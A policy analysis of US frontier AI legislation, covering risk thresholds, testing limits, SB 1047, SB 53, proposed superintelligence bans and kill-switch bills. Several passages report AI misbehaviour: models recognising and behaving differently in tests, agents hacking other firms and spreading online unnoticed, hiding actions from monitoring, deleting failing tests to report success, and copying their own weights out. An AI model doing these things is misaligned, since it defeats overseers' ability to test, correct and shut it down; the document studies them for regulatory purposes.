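A statute could cap the harm that a model is expected to add each year. Expected harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The model's contribution is the difference between the expected harm with it and without it. In a hypothetical case, if criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success causes $1 million in harm, the expected harm is $100 million. If a new model doubles both the attempts and the success rate, the expected harm rises to $400 million, so the model adds $300 million a year.

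Real figures are much harder to find. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion.) Their best public evidence of what a model can do comes from a 32-step practice attack on a corporate network, which doesn't directly measure success against real targets. They chose the remaining values themselves, for illustration. The $500 billion also doesn't match what the statutes measure. It is an annual total that includes spending on defence, while California's SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

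Many developers assess how much risk a model adds to a baseline, rather than its absolute risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baselines vary too. One company may compare its model with human experts, another with its own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with each release, risk can build up without anyone exceeding a limit. For example, if a rule allowed each new model to be 10% riskier than its predecessor, ten generations of lawful models could raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level.

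### What a passed test proves

A legislature could do without a unit and require a model to pass a test for dangerous capabilities, but a pass is weak evidence of safety. Testers have to elicit a capability, or draw it out, with good prompts, software tools and sometimes extra training, and if they do this badly, a dangerous model can pass. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluator METR in which differences in elicitation changed the results on agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did. In its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

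Models can also recognise tests. For *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone in the real world, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. A randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

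Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The figures also depend on the method, since a set of questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it.

Other evidence suggests that some models do behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signals of being under test changed its safety-related behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because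 the model voiced such awareness so often that the results would have been unreliable.

A regulator can't correct for this by adding a safety margin, because the error can go in either direction. A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it is being tested, or worse because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Test results also go out of date. A test describes one model, with one set of tools, on one date, and the tools keep improving after the model is on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification", such as publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That addresses part of the problem, but the definition covers only changes in how the model is deployed. If outsiders discover a better way to draw out a dangerous capability, the old result is just as outdated,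 but the definition doesn't count their discovery as a modification.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. But if testers get a model to carry out a workable attack, they have shown that it has that capability, whatever else they may have missed. A statute can therefore sensibly attach duties to a failed test, but it can't treat a passed test as proof that the model is safe.

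### Reasonable care in California

California's SB 1047 went through three wordings on this point. According to the amendments on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site, an early version exempted a developer from some duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. A later version called for "reasonable assurance" that the model had none. Few developers could honestly have claimed to meet either standard, given the limits of testing.

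The bill's final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required "reasonable care", the ordinary duty in negligence law to be as careful as a reasonable person would be in the same situation. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, stresses that this standard was much weaker than the bill's critics supposed, because developers didn't have to prove anything or prevent every harm.

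Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol that would satisfy its legal duty. That duty was to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. For most of the listed causes, critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A court would have had to judge whether the precautions were reasonable and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

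A separate clause prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and made no exception for a developer that had been careful. A company could have followed the best available practice, tested thoroughly and still broken the law if a court decided afterwards that the remaining risk was too high. The bill gave no probability at which a risk became unreasonable.

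Other parts of the bill were more definite. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, so a judge would at least have had a good record to work from.

When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that it singled out models by cost and size, and that it applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He did not mention the reasonable-care wording. He wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. It is hard to do both, because current tests can't supply most of the evidence he asked for. A later analysis for the California State Assembly acknowledged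 that waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jumped suddenly.

### The Senate talks and ARI's minimum standards

In September 2026, Senate negotiators debated a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary would be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

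The power to request proof is a bigger change than the duty itself. In an ordinary negligence case, the question of reasonable care comes up after someone has been hurt, and the injured person has to show that the defendant was careless. Under the Senate proposal, the question could come up at any time, and the developer would have to justify its precautions. That suits a harm too serious to wait for, but it also means that an official has to assess the developer's answer without the evidence an accident would provide.

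Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar held talks on AI safety, but by 11 September they disagreed over how far to go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. In October she published a framework of six principles that included mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

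Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also wants mandatory standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in August 2026, asserts that no law or proposal so far requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The group's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have a regulator write minimum standards for every developer's framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. The standards would cover five areas:

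- chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons
- hacking
- the automation of AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each area, the developer would have to state the test results or model behaviour at which it must act, and explain why its testing methods are sufficient. ARI distinguishes between checking that a developer follows its framework, which accredited private firms might eventually help to do, and deciding whether the framework is adequate, which only the government could do.

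Developers would know the requirements in advance, as they would with a rule, and the regulator could change them without a new statute. But the blueprint does not set a level of acceptable risk, so the regulator would have to choose one using the same tests and limited evidence as everyone else.

ARI also wants the regulator to be able to relax a technical requirement as the science improves, but never to expose the public to "lower safety margins" than in the previous cycle. To apply that rule, officials would have to compare the margins under the old and new requirements, and nobody has a unit of risk for doing so. A cautious official would probably read the rule to mean that no requirement may ever be dropped, and developers would go on running tests that were no longer informative.

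### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a direct answer. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed outside bodies would apply the definition to very large developers. The bill has no formula, but on the simplest reading a model passes if

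B > p × L

B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe once the safeguards are in place, and L is the loss if it happens.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would bring benefits of $10 billion and that the catastrophe people fear would cost $1 trillion. The model passes only if the probability of catastrophe is below $10 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 1%. One expert reads the developer's test results and puts the probability at 0.01%, while another reads the same results and puts it at 5%. The first would pass the model and the second would fail it, and the definition doesn't specify whose estimate to use.

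Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because there is more than one respectable way to do it. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 5% is about 2.5%. The geometric mean (the square root of their product), which forecasters often prefer for small probabilities, is about 0.22%.

| Probability used | Expected loss | Set against $10 billion of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (optimistic expert) | $0.1 billion | Passes |
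| 0.22% (geometric mean) | $2.2 billion | Passes |
| 2.5% (ordinary average) | $25 billion | Fails |
| 5% (pessimistic expert) | $50 billion | Fails |

The benefits are also open to argument. If the developer forecasts benefits of $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the permitted probability of catastrophe rises from 1% to 10%. The most useful models, which tend to be the most capable, would be allowed the most risk. The developer has the best information about the benefits and a strong incentive to forecast high. The definition doesn't specify whether the developer's own profits count or only the gains to everyone else.

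Someone would also have to put a dollar value on lives, because the bill's catastrophes include deaths and serious injuries. At a hypothetical $10 million per life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, and the break-even probability for the $10 billion model drops to 0.1%.

People may also argue over whether the weighing should happen at all. The bill counts only a "foreseeable and material" risk as catastrophic, and its definitions set no minimum probability for a material risk. A developer that believed the 0.01% estimate could argue that its model had no catastrophic risk to weigh.

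A less obvious weakness is that the test compares totals. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula in negligence law, a further precaution is required if it would cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose the $10 billion model has a 0.5% probability of causing the $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. A $1 million filter would halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $2.5 billion. Hand's formula would require the filter, but the FRONTIER Act's definition would not, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it. A drafter could fix this by adding a duty to take any further precaution whose cost is reasonable in proportion to the risk it removes, much as British nuclear operators must between their two limits.

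Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and to harms nobody can quantify. Still, the definition takes into account the benefits lost when a useful model is refused, and it requires an assessor to write down the estimates behind a verdict so that others can challenge them. It also gives a clear answer when experts disagree, provided their estimates all fall on the same side of the break-even point. If every credible estimate for the $10 billion model were between 0.001% and 0.1%, the model would pass on all of them, even though the highest could be a hundred times the lowest.

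### Can courts manage without a number?

Many lawyers would find this demand for precision odd, because the law routinely uses open standards. No statute sets an acceptable complication rate for surgeons. Judges and juries who apply Hand's formula reach verdicts even though they seldom have figures for any of its terms. US drug regulators approve a medicine when its benefits outweigh its risks for the people who will take it, a standard very close to the wording of the FRONTIER Act.

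But those standards draw on a great deal of experience. Thousands of surgeons perform the same operation, so an expert witness can tell a court what a competent one would have done. A drug company tries its product on volunteers, usually against a comparison group, before the public can buy it. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration considers the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that the malfunction harms the patient and the number of patients exposed, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Anterola and colleagues' formula uses similar terms, but for medical devices, trials and hospital records can supply the values.

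Frontier AI has no such record, and building one would take a long time. To be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe per release is below 1%, an observer would need to see about 300 comparable releases without a catastrophe (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). By then the models would have changed so much that the early releases would no longer be comparable.

With so few firms, industry custom is also a poor guide to reasonable care, since all of them may be omitting the same precaution. Courts can require more than custom does. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Most other tugs didn't carry radios either, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. That court ruled after two barges had sunk, and it had evidence that a forecast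 would have kept the tugs in port. A court ruling on a frontier model before anything has gone wrong has no comparable loss or evidence to examine.

If the law waits until something has gone wrong, the harm may be impossible to undo. A drug company can withdraw a bad drug, but nobody can recall model weights once other people have copied them. A company also can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $200 billion causes a loss of $1 trillion, other people bear the remaining $800 billion. If the probability of that loss is 1%, the developer's expected liability is $2 billion but the expected harm is $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. An open standard for catastrophic risk therefore has to apply before the harm occurs, when a court has the least evidence to judge by.

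Even then, a duty of care would cover obvious carelessness, such as a developer skipping the tests in its own plan, or releasing a model with no filter after seeing it give a novice working help with a pathogen. A court could find against such a developer without estimating any probability. The duty would be much less useful against a developer that had run every test properly and sided with the expert who said 0.01%.

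Safety work is easier to judge where it resembles older work. SB 1047 required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections for a model's weights, a standard courts could apply today. Data theft is common, security specialists broadly agree on the basic precautions, and an expert witness could tell a jury whether a developer had taken them.

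## Can a law ban a capability or require an off switch?

A legislature could avoid the question of acceptable risk by banning the most dangerous kind of AI, or by making developers keep an off switch that officials can order them to use. Members of Congress introduced bills of both kinds in 2026. These bills are easy to explain to voters, but their terms need about as much defining as those of a safety standard.

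### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if its cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of humans over a "broad range" of domains, or if someone could easily alter it to reach that level. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

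The word "match" makes the first definition much wider than the bill's title suggests. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people, while AI that only equals them is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could cite that statement as evidence that Astra meets the definition. The definition also doesn't specify whether a system has to match an average adult or the best specialist, or how many domains count as a broad range.

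The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

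Schlangen objects that the first characteristic describes models already in use. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. Read literally, the list also covers some ordinary software. Programs that search for good training settings have automated a small part of AI research for years, and poker programs deceive humans when they bluff.

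The sponsors may want the strongest current models covered, since their bill would pause advanced development anyway. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A model that speeds up the search for drugs can probably also speed up the search for better training methods, and the first characteristic would ban it for that ability even if its owner used it only to find drugs.

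If a court treats the six characteristics as examples and not as a complete list, the phrase "could lead to" would let a prosecutor add a long memory or skill at programming, since either could lead to more capable AI. People who break the law would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so an engineer could go to prison for consciously ignoring a substantial risk that her system had a banned characteristic. Montana's court struck down a vague speed limit in a case about a traffic ticket, and judges tend to be stricter about wording when the penalty is prison.

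The sponsors make a better case for acting than for this bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their models hacked into other companies' systems. More than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The press release also quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if their models became too dangerous to operate safely. The bill would hold the companies to those promises. Casar added that no other industry sets its safety rules by its own tolerance for risk.

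All of this happened with models that few people would call superintelligent, so it is at least as strong an argument for a power to test and stop current models as for a permanent ban on future ones. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, gave the sponsors credit but called for "a more measured approach".

### A narrower ban on self-improving AI

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna had already announced a Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and impose criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

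Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* describes a hypothetical company with a model that outperforms its top researchers at improving AI. The company would have good reason to use the model to develop its successor, which would be even better at improving AI. The fear is that people could lose control at some point in this loop and be unable to regain it.

Even a one-page version of Casar's bill would need to define recursive self-improvement. The Ban Act, which he pointed to when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, uses the term once and never defines it. Suppose an AI agent at a company proposes a change to the training method, runs experiments and finds that the change works, and the company then trains its next model that way. The agent hasn't altered itself, because the next model has different weights. A clause that only stopped models from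 changing their own weights would not cover this case, which is the usual way AI helps to improve AI.

The clause would also have to specify what counts as an improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists new network architectures, training methods, data and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work on longer tasks). If the law covered only training methods, a company could still automate its work on scaffolding. The paper also leaves open whether fully automated research would keep accelerating, so banning automation is different from banning runaway acceleration. A ban on automation can apply early but affects a lot of harmless engineering, while a ban on runaway acceleration requires somebody to measure the acceleration.

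METR's estimate shows why the measurement would be hard to use in court. Suppose a company's progress has doubled from 1 unit a month to 2. If AI tools account for 60% of the increase, the company would have managed 1.4 units without them, so the tools have multiplied its pace by 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.4. If the tools account for the whole increase, they have doubled its pace. A law against using AI to double the pace of research would cover the company in the second case but not the first, so the verdict would depend on an estimate of what its engineers would have achieved without the tools.

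Regulating how a company works would be easier. A statute could require a named employee to approve every change to a frontier model's training code before a run begins, and require the company to keep records of the approvals. An inspector could check those records in an afternoon. A company could get around the rule by having one engineer approve 3,000 changes a day without reading them. A cap on approvals per person would be crude, but an inspector could check that too.

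### Banning an outcome

Some campaigners want a law against building any AI that could cause human extinction. The Ban Act's second definition, about the disempowerment of humanity, is close to that. Lawyers object that nobody could enforce such a law in time. A prosecutor would have to prove before any catastrophe that the system could cause one, and the developer's experts would testify that it couldn't. If prosecutors waited until after the catastrophe, there might be no court to hear the case. Meanwhile, the company's lawyers would be looking for loopholes in the text.

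The law often punishes people for creating a danger before any harm results, but usually by prohibiting something the police can check. In most US states, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% has committed an offence even if she drives safely, and a breath test can detect it. There is no comparable test for an outcome-based ban on AI.

One reply is that campaigners against superintelligence can leave the list of banned capabilities to the people who draft the statute. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons had a simple name, but its text identified guns by model and by features such as a bayonet mount, and limited new magazines to ten rounds. That precedent isn't very encouraging, because some of the listed features had little to do with how deadly a gun was. Manufacturers removed them and went on selling similar rifles, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A legislator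 who asks a campaigner exactly what the law should prohibit also needs a more specific answer than "anything that leads to extinction" to pass on to the drafters.

Another reply is that the response to a danger this large shouldn't depend on legal wording. If the leaders of the United States and China came to believe that superintelligence would kill their own children, they could forbid a list of activities, plus anything else with the same result, and enforce the ban with sanctions or military strikes. Governments have sometimes treated nuclear proliferation that way. States can deal with each other like this, but a US company accused of breaking a federal statute gets a trial, where the court must decide whether the statute's wording covers what the company did.

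Nuclear controls also apply to physical materials. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce in secret and which inspectors can weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount with which a country could make a bomb. Governments can therefore act long before anyone has a weapon.

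The closest AI equivalent of plutonium is a large stock of advanced chips. If superintelligence requires training runs many times larger than today's, a cap on training compute could work much as limits on plutonium do, and a court could apply it. If it mainly requires a better algorithm, regulators may have nothing physical to measure. Within months of o1's release, university researchers had taught small open models to reason in a similar way for a few thousand dollars. Nobody knows which of these describes superintelligence, so a cap could be enforced but might not prevent it.

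### The kill-switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It came days after a frontier model had hacked another AI company, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to be able to do four things:

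- stop a model from running for its users
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the model down

The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. That matters if a hospital or power company depends on the model. The bill doesn't define "shut down" or mention training. California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a full shutdown to include stopping a model's training, and training is when a company might first notice that something is wrong.

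The duty falls on companies that operate a model costing more than $100 million in computing power, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lab that uses its model only in-house therefore needs no switch. Even for covered companies, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception would excuse a company whose switch failed in an emergency and was fixed three weeks later.

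*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary of Homeland Security can give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, so an order based on it would come after that harm had occurred.

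Other kinds require no harm. They include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last of these is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to report success is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and the company would have 15 days to report it. With millions of people using such agents, the department could receive more reports than it could read. The Secretary's response has to be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over a deleted test but would not reduce the number of reports.

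The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Anthropic reported in September that its models' intrusions took place during cybersecurity tests, which a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment open to the internet is hardly controlled. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion covers a real break-in at another firm. A drafter could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

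### Copies that the developer doesn't control

An off switch on the developer's servers doesn't stop a copy running somewhere else. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them, and the bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. A large cloud company that sells access to the model needs its own switch if it earns $500 million a year from that model. Smaller hosts don't need one, and a host abroad may ignore an American order. The Secretary has to consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions each year, but a wider definition would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

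Lieu answers that the models causing trouble now are closed ones. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he points out that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without permission. An off switch would help with such a model if it was still running where the developer could reach it. The bill counts a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. If the model then copied those weights to an outside server, the company could fully obey a shutdown order while the copy kept running.

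### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can also issue a partial order, such as one that cuts off one group of users or allows the model to run only with certain safeguards. The Act does not list a shutdown capability among the things a developer's framework must cover.

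The Secretary must start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there isn't time. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it waits until then, the Secretary has until 10 April to rule. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days. If the Secretary issues a final order on 14 April, it lasts 90 days, until 13 July, and renewing it takes a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary can't repeat a provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

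| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act emergency orders |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| First appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours, with a decision in five days | Hearing on request within 10 days, with a decision in 30 |
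| Court review | Appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | District court, once there is a final order |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

A court can block a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A 45-day suspension would cost a product that brings in $10 billion a year about $1.2 billion in revenue. The hearing officer works for the Secretary who imposed the suspension. A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying that test mostly ask whether the official considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. They don't have to estimate the risk themselves, which they would be poorly placed to do.

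An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid it by distillation. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it doesn't reach someone unconnected to them who has already downloaded the weights and runs the model at home.

As written, the two bills conflict. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law can authorise such a restriction only if it expressly refers to the section that sets out this procedure, and the kill-switch bill does not. If Congress passed both, a developer could challenge a Homeland Security order on that ground during an emergency. Without this conflict, the bills could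 complement each other, since the kill-switch bill requires a working switch and the FRONTIER Act has the more careful procedure for using it.

### What would show that a risk is imminent?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office repeats the phrase without explaining it. A risk can be present even if the harm is years away. A 25-year-old smoker, for example, has a present risk of lung cancer. Read literally, the definition makes every existing catastrophic risk imminent, so the Secretary could suspend a model for dangers that the ordinary audits are supposed to handle. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning, since Congress must have intended "imminent" to add something, but developers would not know that meaning until a judge ruled.

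The size of the harm limits the Secretary's power to suspend a model more than the timing of the harm does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. A model that breaks out of its test environment may have to be reported even if it harms no one. But the Secretary can suspend the model only if there is a catastrophic risk, above the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so officials could know about a series of escapes and still lack grounds to suspend it.

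The evidence is probably strongest when a model is already on sale and its safeguards are failing. Testers might show that it gives novices working help with a pathogen, while the company's logs show users getting past the filter that should block such requests. An order would also do some good, because the developer still controls the model. If a hostile group has stolen the weights, the evidence may be just as clear, but suspending the developer's service wouldn't affect the stolen copy. Stopping a model's training partway through would prevent the danger altogether, but the Secretary would have to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and the developer could produce a different one.

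At a hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and the bill doesn't define that phrase either. US procurement rules use it for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a low bar. The Secretary must apply any methods the department has published for assessing such risks before making a finding, but if it has published none, no technical assessment is necessary. A department that wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any, though developers would need them to know which results could get a model suspended.

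The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has a better definition of imminent danger that Congress could borrow. It covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that receives an outside assessment has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes. An emergency order would be justified if people were already bypassing a filter to get help with a pathogen, but not if the developer could repair a weakness through that process before anyone was likely to exploit it.

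## What do the laws already passed require, and have they worked?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans. The laws don't specify how safe the AI must be. US securities law works in much the same way, since a company may sell shares in a very risky business as long as it describes the risks honestly.

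By early December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, was in force, and it had been for eleven months. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The evidence on whether such laws work therefore comes only from SB 53, which faced a hard test in the summer of 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, when it brings in outside assessors, how it secures model weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year.

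The word "approaches" gives developers wide discretion. For example, a developer can address the item on outside assessors by writing that it uses them when it sees fit. An earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", according to an analysis written for the California State Assembly.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it also has to publish a transparency report. For smaller frontier developers, the report is mostly basic product information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. Developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five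 years.

The public learns much less about internal models. A large developer sends a confidential summary of any risk assessment to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer picks.

A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to tell Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report to Cal OES must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. These reports are confidential too, but Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027.

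SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. Developers can't silence them by contract or punish them, and large developers have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices strange traffic may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her, but only if she had reason to think the company was breaking the law.

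The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 53 minutes. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so a lab that has trained a huge model but has no customers must report critical incidents but faces no penalty under the Act if it doesn't.

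### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, mostly follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

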